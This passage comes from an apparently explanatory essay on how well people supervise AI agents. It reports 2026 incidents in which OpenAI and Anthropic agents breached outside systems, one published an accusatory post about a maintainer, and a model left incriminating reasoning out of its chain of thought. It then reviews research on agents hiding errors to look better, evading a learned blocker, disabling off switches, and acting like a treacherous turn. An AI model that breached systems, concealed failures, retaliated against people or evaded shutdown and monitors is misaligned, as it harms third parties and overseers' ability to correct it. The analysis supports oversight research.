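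The agents took roughly 17,600 actions in those four and a half days. Most came in a single day, at an average of at least one every ten seconds, so no person could have judged each one as it happened. Hugging Face later used AI to reconstruct the attack from its logs, and estimated that this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers.

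Hugging Face stopped the attack, but only after the agents had taken some internal data and four private code repositories. It found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. Afterwards it changed its alarms so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day. The attack had spread over a weekend, so this change suggests the old alarms reached people too slowly.

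On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were still breaking into OpenAI's internal systems. A security alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had collected. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI then learned it was responsible by finding out that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials because of the attack.

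OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July but took longer to shut everything down. It had stopped the tests on 19 and 20 July, and by 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with the family of models involved. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running.

Outsiders were also the first to notice AI agents misbehaving on a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reported in September that researchers had found the agents had made more than 15,000 edits, and that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, but the agents kept trying to use the site. The activity stopped abruptly only after visitors linked to OpenAI had looked at it. The moderators could see the misbehaviour and clean up after it, but they had no control over the agents.

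### Breaches found in old records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told the machines were not connected.

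Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

The review took about a day to find evidence that had been in Anthropic's records for up to about 16 weeks. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The transcripts also contained the models' written reasoning, so the review was not a pure case of action monitoring. Unauthorised connections to real organisations would have been visible without the reasoning, but it helped to show what the models believed they were doing.

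OpenAI was much slower to find an incident in Australia. One of its agents, researching medical spending, gained access to non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 18 June, which was early morning on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament in November.

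OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. It waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the website. The agency's security team found the message almost 36 hours later, during its daily check of an inbox for public tip-offs, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

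The agency first read about the agent's action twelve weeks after it happened. OpenAI took up to eight of those weeks to find the incident and another four to report it. Its review found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, so the delay may have done little harm. If the agent had altered the statistics, people could have relied on false figures for twelve weeks.

In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, but now thought it better to share partial information early. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its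 agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day searching through old records.

### How long discovery took

Each delay in the table runs from the first known action to the first time anyone noticed it, which is often much earlier than the public announcement. Google confirmed in September that it had also had breaches, dating from May. The confirmation date doesn't show when anyone first noticed them, so most of Google's row is unknown.

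| Incident | Agent acted | Discovered | Who noticed first | Delay | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised messages and internet use at OpenAI | From 12 May | Late May | An OpenAI team | About 2 weeks | No effective fix before July |
| Takeover of an internal OpenAI service | 26 June | 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool | 1 day | Run continued; service taken offline 5 July |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 9–13 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring software | At most 4½ days | Access cut off, systems rebuilt |
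| Renewed activity inside OpenAI | From 9 July | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | 10 days | Tests stopped, model shut down by 25 July |
| Posts on a German wiki | Unknown | By June | Probably the moderators | Unknown | Pages deleted; activity stopped later |
| Medicare website | 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | At most 55 days | Agency told 10 September, then began repairs |
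| Anthropic's first three incidents | Earliest in April | 23–24 July | Anthropic, reviewing old runs | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Tests stopped, organisations told |
| Google's breaches | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | By 25 September | Unknown | At most 5 days | Run stopped, other work paused |

Automatic tools that checked activity as it happened raised an alarm within days, while incidents found only through later reviews took weeks or months to discover. The incidents themselves may explain part of the difference, because monitoring software has far more to detect in an attack involving thousands of actions than in one agent visiting one website. But people would most want live monitoring for the less noticeable incidents.

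The row for 27 June shows why fast detection isn't enough. The tool detected the problem within about a day and people investigated promptly, but they decided to let the run continue. Judged by detection time alone, this case would look like a success.

The end of an incident is also easy to mistake for a successful intervention. Nobody stopped the agent on the Medicare website while it was there. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model itself stopped when it concluded that its target was real. That was much better than carrying on, but it doesn't show whether a person would have stopped it.

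### When somebody did stop the agent

Some interventions worked. In July, during test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code from an agent. Maintainers decide which contributions go into a shared program, so the code could do no harm through that project until the maintainer accepted it. The maintainer therefore didn't have to act faster than the agent. They didn't have to recognise the attack either, because rejecting the code as badly written or unnecessary would have protected users just as well.

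Someone who rejects an agent's work may still have no control over what it does elsewhere. In one of the 695 incidents from the Carnegie Mellon study, a project maintainer rejected an agent's contribution because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

An automatic check partly succeeded in one of Anthropic's incidents. A Claude model had uploaded a harmful software package to a public registry, and the registry's own security system removed it after about an hour, long before Anthropic discovered the incident. The removal presumably prevented further downloads, but 15 systems had already downloaded and run the package.

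OpenAI reacted faster in September than it had in June. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot without permission on 20 September, and that OpenAI then stopped the run. The company had published an account of the incident by 25 September, so somebody noticed within five days, though not before the agent had reached the chatbot. One quick response doesn't show that OpenAI would catch the next case, especially if that agent left fewer traces. But the decision to stop the run this time does suggest that people respond differently to a warning sign once they have seen what it can lead to.

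### The training pauses

The companies also stopped or delayed work that had not itself gone wrong. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some of its training, announced on 18 August. The company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold until 28 August. After the incident of 20 September, it said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to a series of incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed United States government websites.

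Accounts of Anthropic's pause also differ. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written summary on an incident-tracking site, describes a temporary halt in AI training. According to Anthropic's own post of 31 August, the company halted outside cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, paused only the types of training environment it considered riskier.

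These pauses are good evidence that companies can stop expensive work when they think the danger is serious. But they came after the harm, so they could only protect against later incidents, and whether they did depends on what the companies changed before restarting. OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August, and an agent crossed a limit in a training run about three weeks later. That agent may have exploited a different weakness, in which case the August repairs could have worked as intended but not been enough.

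Pausing all testing also disrupts a company more than stopping a single test, so people may be reluctant to order a pause on an ambiguous sign. The June responders could not cite an attack on another company to justify one. If they had halted all testing and nothing further had happened, their colleagues might well have thought they had overreacted.

### Incidents that never become public

All these cases come from a biased record. A mistake that someone stops in the first minute seldom makes the news, and companies have little reason to announce it. The Carnegie Mellon study excluded 52 candidate cases because the agent had caused no failure or harm. This was reasonable in a study of failures, but it means the study can't measure how often people prevent harm.

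The size of the bias is easy to underestimate. Let s be the share of harmful actions that people stop in time, a the chance that a stopped one becomes public, and b the chance that any other becomes public. The share of public cases in which people succeeded is then

sa ÷ (sa + (1 − s)b).

Suppose people stop 90% of harmful actions, and the public hears about 1% of the actions they stop and half of those they don't. Only about 15% of the public cases would then be successes. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so the long list of failures in 2026 is compatible with both good and bad supervision.

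The record also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed, which makes supervision look better than it is. The Medicare incident would probably still be missing if OpenAI had not searched its old runs, and organisations that don't keep records of their runs can't do the same. The public record therefore contains mostly harm that people noticed too late, and many of the best and worst cases are missing.

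Reviewing every run, whether or not anyone complained, avoids part of this problem. Anthropic's review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Those six runs came from three incidents, none of which Anthropic caught at the time. Even if the company normally caught 63% of such incidents, it would still miss three in a row about 5% of the time, so three misses alone are weak evidence of a low catch rate. The three incidents also shared a cause, a test environment that nobody was monitoring closely enough, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

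Public databases could help by recording more about each incident. Wang and colleagues found that neither of the two databases they used records how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether someone had a chance to stop it, or whether anyone could undo the result. With those details and reports of harm that people prevented, researchers could start to estimate how often supervision works instead of only describing how it fails.

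## Which harmful actions look normal to an observer?

An observer can watch an action from start to finish and still mistake it for good behaviour. An early example is the robot hand that Karnofsky mentioned, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained in simulation in 2017. The hand only moved between an object and the camera, but to the people judging its attempts on video, it looked as if it were grasping the object.

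The hand learned by the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which lets people teach an AI a goal without writing it down. The AI starts with random movements. A person, who needn't be an expert, watches two short clips of the AI and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. Software uses these choices to build a model of the goal, and the AI practises to score well on that model. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

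People gave feedback on only about 0.1% of what the AI did, so each judgement affected roughly a thousand times as much behaviour as the person had seen. If people mistook a hand in front of an object for a hand grasping it, the model of the goal contained the same mistake, and with practice the hand got better at appearing to grasp objects.

The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the image, which made depth easier to judge. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post announcing the research, also warns more generally that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct. A second camera would have exposed this mistake at once, but in other cases an observer could see everything visible and still miss the harm.

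### Five kinds of harm that are easy to miss

A harmful action can look normal when the harm is outside the camera's view, as with the robot hand. A real robot could stack boxes neatly at the front of a shelf while crushing the ones at the back. Another camera or a walk around the shelf would reveal the damage if somebody thought to look there.

Some actions are harmless alone but harmful in combination. Suppose a warehouse has two emergency exits, and its rules let a robot block one of them for a few minutes if the other is clear. Two robots check at the same moment, find both exits clear, and each put a pallet in front of a different one. Someone watching only one of the robots would see it follow the rules. Checking every combination of actions quickly becomes impractical, because 100 actions contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Checking whether the building has at least one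 clear exit is much easier, but this kind of check only covers dangers that somebody has thought of.

Harm can also be slow, or spread over so many people that nobody notices their share of it. Suppose an AI that runs a city's waterworks saves money by using slightly less disinfectant. This gives each of a million residents an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of a stomach illness each year, which adds 100 cases to the usual 5,000. The yearly total already varies by about 70 (the square root of 5,000) by chance, so health officials could easily attribute the extra cases to chance. After four years there would be 400 extra cases, nearly three times the chance variation over that period, and the officials would have good reason to investigate. Real illness rates vary more than this, so the officials would probably take longer to notice.

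In other cases, the observer lacks the expertise to recognise the harm. For example, a robot wiring a house might join aluminium cable to fittings made only for copper. The owner could watch the whole job clearly and see a tidy row of connections, but an electrician would know that these joints can loosen and overheat, perhaps years later. The owner is like the less skilled programmers who overlooked silent defects in an agent's code.

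Finally, the same action can serve a good or a bad purpose. Suppose a robot caretaker carries spare batteries to a storeroom and charges them. It may be preparing for a power cut, or it may be making sure that nobody can stop it by cutting the power. More cameras or a battery expert wouldn't help much, because the robot's actions so far would be exactly the same in either case. The innocent explanation becomes a little more likely if the manager asked for the batteries or a storm is on its way, though a robot with a bad purpose could also wait for a storm.

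### What the observer sees and what is true

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what happens when people train an AI by judging behaviour they can only partly see. Partial observability is the condition of an observer who sees only part of the state of the world and must infer the rest. The mathematics uses three terms:

- The *state* is everything relevant about the AI's environment at one moment. An attempt at a task is a sequence of states, and its real value G is the sum of the rewards for those states.
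- The *observation* is what the observer sees of a state. Two different states can produce the same observation.
- The observer's *belief*, B(s | o), is the probability they give to a sequence of states s after seeing the observations o.

The observer can't judge an attempt by its real value, so they average over everything that might have happened:

judged value = Σ B(s | o) × G(s).

In the robot-hand example, the state includes the distance between the hand and the object, but the observation is a flat picture. Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 points and a false one is worth 0, and the observer believes that nine out of ten pictures that appear to show a grasp show a real one. The observer then gives every such picture 9 points, whether or not the hand is holding anything.

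Lang and colleagues work through an example in which an AI assistant has to install two programs, and the second won't work without the first. The observer sees only a log of messages, and the assistant can keep error messages out of the log. Installing the first program is worth 1 point and the second 10. A failed installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r points because the observer dislikes being misled.

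The values below are for r = 1 and a 50% chance that the second installation works once the first program is in place. When the log doesn't mention an installation, the observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant tried it, failed and hid the failure.

| What the assistant does | Real value | Judged value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −1.2 |
| Tries the second program without the first and hides the failure | −6 | −1.2 |
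| Installs the first program and stops | 1 | −0.2 |
| Tries both and reports any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries both and hides any failure | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The first two policies (rules for choosing actions) both leave an empty log, so the observer can't tell them apart, no matter how many empty logs they study. The observer thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing, which is harmless and worth 0, and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, which is the worst policy in the table and worth −6. The average is therefore −1.2.

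Training on these judgements would select the last policy, although reporting failures is really better. When the second installation fails, a visible error costs the assistant 5 points in the observer's eyes, while silence costs only 20% of 6, or 1.2. Reporting failures looks better only if the observer thinks the chance that silence hides a failure is higher than

5 ÷ (5 + r),

which is about 83% here. The threshold falls if the observer cares more about concealment. If r were 20, it would be 20%. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on this example, the agents switched from hiding errors to reporting them where the formula predicted.

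### Looking better than it is, and paying to look good

The mathematics leads to two kinds of failure. In *deceptive inflation*, the observer rates a policy above the truly best one and overestimates it by more, for example because the policy hides its errors. In *overjustification*, the observer underestimates a policy by less than they would the truly best one, but the policy is actually worse. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who has an hour a week with their supervisor. If the student spends the whole hour proving how much they did last week, the supervisor is well informed, but they haven't planned the next step.

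Their main theorem states that if the best-looking policy isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look the best, the best-looking one must involve at least one of these failures. The reason is fairly simple. For any policy,

judged value = real value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

The policy that looks best to an observer has a higher judged value than the truly best policy but a lower real value. This can happen only if the observer overestimates it more than the truly best policy, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which is called overjustification. The AI doesn't need to intend either, unlike an AI that deliberately behaves well while people are watching.

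In another of their examples, the assistant can install an optional add-on quietly, so that the log mentions only errors, or with a long report that the user would rather not see. A quiet success looks the same as not trying. Suppose the installation works 90% of the time, a success is worth 5 points, and the long report subtracts 1 point. If the observer thinks there is more than a 70% chance that silence means success, the policy that looks best is to skip the installation and let the observer assume it probably worked. If the observer thinks the chance is lower, the policy that looks best is to install the add-on and write the long report. The user wants a quiet installation, but that never looks best to the observer.

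A cleaning robot could face the same choice. It can skip the spare rooms if its owner assumes they are clean, or clean noisily while the owner is trying to work if the owner is suspicious. Observers can't solve the problem just by becoming more suspicious. In a version of the two-program example where the second installation usually fails, the assistant should install the first program and stop. A very suspicious observer takes the silence for a hidden failure, so the assistant looks better to them if it attempts the second installation and usually fails openly.

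### When better modelling can remove the problem

These results depend on the observer providing unlimited comparisons, always having the same goals, and being more likely to prefer whichever attempt looks better. The observer must also average correctly over everything they believe might have happened. The main theorem requires each state to always produce the same observation. Lang and colleagues concede that real people don't reason like this, but expect practical problems to be at least as bad as the ones they describe.

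That may be too pessimistic in some settings, because the observer in the model can only watch and compare. A homeowner can open the spare room door, and a user can try to run the program. On the other hand, the model leaves out AIs' reports to the observer on how well they did, which would give AIs another way to mislead people.

The gap between judged and real value also depends on how well the observer knows the AI. An observer who knew its policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge it correctly on average, even without watching it. They would know, for example, that this assistant always hides its errors and that half its installations fail. In practice, people watch an AI because they don't know its policy.

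Training could account for an observer's limited view by using a correct model of what they see and believe, but some uncertainty about their goals may remain. Lang and colleagues call this the *ambiguity*. In the two-program example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to suppress errors. Suppose the observer thinks both cases are equally likely and values the log at 11 points. Their choices would fit both cases being worth 11, but would fit equally well if an ordinary success were worth 1 and a success where the assistant was ready to suppress errors were worth 21. Training based on the second set of values would teach the assistant to suppress errors, even with a correct model of the observer's beliefs.

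In mathematical terms, the ambiguity is

ker B ∩ im Γ.

Here ker B contains every change to the values of attempts that averages to zero under the observer's beliefs, whatever the observer sees, and im Γ contains the values that can come from giving each state a fixed reward. If only zero belongs to both, the observer's choices determine the real values up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. The add-on example meets this condition because its states also occur in attempts that the observer can tell apart, and these provide the missing information.

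Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four versions of their examples, using a simulated observer. Ordinary training missed the best policy in all four, while training that allowed for the observer's limited view found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained under their theory. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the values.

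This is much harder to do for a real person, because nobody can write down all of a person's beliefs and people don't think about every detail of the environment. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 paper, addresses how to describe such beliefs. Lang and colleagues also mention the option of combining many partial observations that are easy to collect with a few complete ones that are harder to collect.

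The model fits the crushed boxes well, since another view could reveal the difference. It can also describe the homeowner who doesn't recognise bad wiring, if the observation is what the person takes in rather than everything that reaches their eyes. It fits the batteries less well because its states describe the environment, which doesn't include the robot's purpose. Even an observer who saw the complete state of the storeroom would have to guess what the robot planned to do next.

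### Reading the reasoning as well

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. If the robot caretaker wrote that it wanted the batteries so that nobody could switch it off, observers would learn its motive, which camera footage could not show them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that such text could reveal a model's goals before the model did anything wrong.

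OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares this approach with action monitoring. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, carried out a range of tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as the monitor and answered questions about what Astra had done. Sometimes the monitor had access only to Astra's reasoning, sometimes only to its actions and final answers, and sometimes to everything.

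Most of the tests came from a suite that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In some, the monitor had to judge whether a change to the task, such as an added hint, had influenced Astra's answer. In others, it had to identify which steps Astra had taken to solve a problem, or whether Astra's work had a particular property, such as cheating on a coding task. OpenAI then checked the monitor's judgements against the correct answers. The score reflected both hits and correct rejections.

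Monitors that could read Astra's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions. But many of the tests favoured access to reasoning, because the monitor had to identify what had influenced an answer or how the model had reached it. A monitor that saw only actions had to infer this from the result. The tasks also involved answering questions and using computers, so the comparison is weaker evidence about physical mistakes such as a crushed box, where the result matters more than the reason for it.

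Reasoning may also be becoming less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that its new model, Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. According to the system card, this was mostly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that left out evidence the monitor needed, and sometimes wrote almost none. The difference mostly disappeared when Astra reasoned at greater length, but it remained in two groups of tests. In those tests, Astra's answers shifted in response to a change in the task, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of the change.

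Monitoring Astra by its actions alone worked better than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks some of this improvement is real, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them, but attributes some to quirks of the tests. Even so, monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions in other tests. But if violations leave less evidence in the reasoning, people should trust reasoning less when it shows no sign of misbehaviour.

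The decline may have happened because more capable models need to write less down. Another explanation, which is speculative, is that Astra has a "looped" design that runs each word through the same layers several times, so more of its computation is hidden. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) found no evidence that looped models are systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. But the models it tested were far smaller than Astra, so the explanation could still be right. On three of the eight tasks, adding loops made the models' actions much less informative but left their reasoning about as informative as before. Because either can become more or less informative without the other changing, a company needs to measure both.

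*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) says this kind of monitoring requires that whenever a model carries out a harmful action that needs reasoning, the incriminating part of that reasoning appears in the text in a form the monitor can read. This condition covers only actions that need reasoning. A robot might need a long plan to take over a building's power supply, but hardly any thought to carry one more battery to a storeroom. The monitor also has to recognise incriminating reasoning when it reads it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) therefore treats the share of harmful behaviour that monitors catch as the most important measure, and notes that a model can score well on every measure of the quality of its reasoning text and still evade them.

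Reading the AI's reasoning would help most with the batteries. It might help with the crushed boxes if the robot had detected the damage. It would do little about the blocked exits, because neither robot had information about what the other was doing. It might also do little at the waterworks, where the AI may not have detected that it is making people ill. The homeowner might even be worse off, because a confident explanation of the wiring could reassure someone who doesn't know enough to question it.

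Many robots also produce no written reasoning. The memory-card arm, for instance, turned camera images and measurements of its own movement directly into motion. Seeing actions helps monitors even when a model does write out its reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage secretly, monitors that could see its actions caught it more often than monitors that saw only its reasoning.

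### Do the consequences show in time?

Even when a harmful action looks normal, people can often discover the harm later, when it affects somebody, then trace it back to the AI and correct the AI's behaviour. The robot hand would fail as soon as it had to lift something, and the user would notice a missing program when they tried to run it. How much this helps depends on how much harm happens first and whether people can still stop the rest.

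| Example | How the harm eventually shows | In time? |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes crushed at the back of a shelf | Someone takes a box from the back | Usually |
| Both emergency exits blocked | People can't get out during a fire | No |
| Too little disinfectant in the water | Illness figures rise over several years | Only for people not yet affected |
| Aluminium cable in copper fittings | A joint overheats | Only if somebody notices before it starts a fire |
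| Batteries stored for a bad purpose | The robot keeps running after someone cuts the power | No, if people have no other way to stop it |

The reply works best for harm outside the camera's view, since somebody usually uses or inspects the result before much depends on it. The exception is hidden harm that is severe from the start, such as a gas leak behind a wall. The reply works less well where the observer lacks expertise, because an untrained person may ignore any warning a fault gives, such as a smell of burning.

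When harm is slow or widespread, its consequences show up too late to help the people already affected. In the waterworks example, about 400 extra people have been ill by the time the illness figures look suspicious. Collecting the figures is still worthwhile, because correcting the AI would protect everyone else. But officials would have to rule out other causes before they thought of the disinfectant, since nothing in the figures points to the AI.

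Consequences give no useful warning when individually harmless actions suddenly combine into something dangerous. For example, blocked fire exits cause no harm that anyone could learn from until a fire starts, and then people may have only a minute or two to intervene. A routine check of the exits would find the problem earlier, but that requires people to look for the danger rather than wait for its consequences.

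A hidden bad purpose is the most serious case, because the AI can choose when the consequences appear. The robot caretaker's batteries do no harm in the storeroom, and they may even be useful during an ordinary power cut. As in a treacherous turn, the first clear sign of the robot's purpose may come only when nobody can stop it. The building's managers could try to find out sooner with a power-cut drill, just as a fire drill would reveal the blocked exits. But a robot that recognised the drill could let them switch it off and wait to be turned back on.

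## Does an AI learn the right lesson when people stop it?

Blocking an action prevents the damage it would have done, but the AI may try the same thing again. Its later behaviour depends on what it learned from the block, which may be nothing, or something the operator didn't mean to teach. Repeated blocking can be enough as long as a supervisor stays in place, but to do without one, people also have to change how the AI behaves later.

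### Four and a half hours of blocking

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether an AI could learn by trial and error without ever causing a catastrophe. They used three Atari games, which have no real stakes, so they chose one outcome in each to count as a catastrophe. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and saw each action before it took effect. If the action would have caused a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one and the AI received a penalty.

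After about four and a half hours, the person stopped supervising. The team used the record of blocked and permitted actions to train a classifier, the Blocker, to make the same decisions. The Blocker took over for the next 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
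| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | About 1 per 10,000 frames, down from 50 |

Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The supervised agents in Pong and Space Invaders still learned to play well.

The team chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up. Many real accidents can't be prevented that late. A player who loses a point in Pong may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier, and only a supervisor who understood the game well could have blocked it.

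Road Runner was harder because the agent gained from the catastrophe. Dying at the right moment makes it repeat part of the first level, where it scores more than it would on the second. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare until about 16 million frames into training. The agent then found a way of dying that the Blocker didn't recognise, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers found the cause by watching videos of the games. They spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

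The agent got past the Blocker without needing a plan. It tried many actions at random, and the points it earned reinforced the one that worked.

### An agent that keeps trying

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether penalties alone would be enough. A person blocked every catastrophe at first. After that, nobody blocked them, but the agent received large penalties for causing them. It caused far fewer catastrophes than an unsupervised agent, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the three games.

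The researchers investigated the reason in Pong, using an agent that had mastered the game under the Blocker but still attempted the forbidden move about once in every 80 games. Removing the randomness from its choices didn't help, but the attempts stopped when the researchers also switched off further learning. The agent had been forgetting the lesson because, while it stayed away from the bottom of the screen, it received no more penalties there, and new learning gradually overwrote the old. Its probability of choosing the forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%.

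A robot that keeps learning while it works could relapse in the same way. After a month of good behaviour, its operator might correctly conclude that the correction had worked, but the robot could still misbehave the following month. Switching off learning would preserve the lesson, but the robot could no longer adapt to a new floor or a worn gripper.

### Why rare mistakes take longer to teach

The time a person has to spend supervising depends on how often the agent makes the mistake. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

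C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about four and a half hours.

Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, ρ rose to about 100,000. Had they started with such an agent, the researchers would have needed 110 days of continuous watching, or more than 300 eight-hour shifts, to collect the same 120 examples. The estimate for another Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, is at least a year, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from.

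So the better an agent behaves, the more labour it takes to teach a Blocker about the agent's remaining mistakes. The labels would probably get worse too, because people are much more likely to miss rare events. With ρ at 100,000, the supervisor would see one attempted catastrophe about every 22 hours. Any attempt the supervisor missed would enter the training data as an example of safe behaviour.

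As one remedy, the team suggests starting with agents that seek out catastrophes, so that the supervisor sees many of them early. This is harmless in a video game, but a real robot would attempt far more catastrophes, and the supervisor would have to block every one. The team also suggests calling a person only when the agent enters an unfamiliar situation, but then the program that triggers the call must never miss a new danger.

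### What an override does to learning

An operator's intervention can change what an AI learns even if the operator isn't trying to teach it anything. Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside to keep it dry, so the robot earns nothing. Going outside is then worth about 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

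Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. This depends on how the agent estimates the value of an action. Q-learning, a common method, adds the immediate reward to the value of the best action available next, even if the operator then forces a different one. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually comes next, so shutdowns lower its estimates of the actions that lead to them. Q-learning's estimates don't change, which makes it safely interruptible, and a small modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

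The proof for Q-learning requires the stop button to fail sometimes at first, so that the agent can learn what happens when nobody interrupts it. The chance that the button works rises towards 100% only over time, which would be hard to accept on a machine that could injure someone. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which means that none of its mistakes are permanent.

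Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the operator has given the robot the right goal. If the goal is wrong, safe interruptibility stops the robot learning this from interruptions. The warehouse robot would keep going out in the rain, and somebody would have to fetch it every time. That is still better than a robot that learns to disable its off switch. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that designers could make even an idealised agent too powerful for any real computer to run safely interruptible, provided its environment has no randomness. So intelligence alone doesn't make an agent resist interruption, though the proof doesn't show that the agents people build will accept it.

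### Which learning rules treat the supervisor as an obstacle

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares four learning methods in small simulated worlds. In one world, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In another, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky, which earns a small reward but makes many of its later moves random, as damage to a robot's motors might.

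| Learning method | What it learns from | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action available next | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The action the agent would choose next | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action that actually happens next | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | The total reward of each whole policy | Yes | No |

The first two methods ignore any difference between the action the agent chooses and the action that takes place, so they leave the off switch alone but don't learn to avoid the whisky. The other two take the difference into account, so they avoid the whisky but disable the switch. A designer can sometimes get the benefits of both by choosing which disturbances the agent treats as part of its environment. For example, a robot could treat damage to its motors as part of its environment, but not its operator's overrides.

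In a third environment, the agent could earn extra reward by exploiting a flaw in its task. A supervisor tested its policy in simulation and stopped the real task if the simulated agent exploited the flaw. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa exploited it everywhere, so the supervisor stopped them every time. Empirical Sarsa settled for a lower reward in simulation, where nobody intervened. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task.

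Langlois and Everitt compare this last result to a treacherous turn, although the agent had no understanding of its supervisor and its policy simply earned the most reward. They argue that the two agents the supervisor kept catching are the most desirable, despite earning the least reward, because their failures make the flaw obvious.

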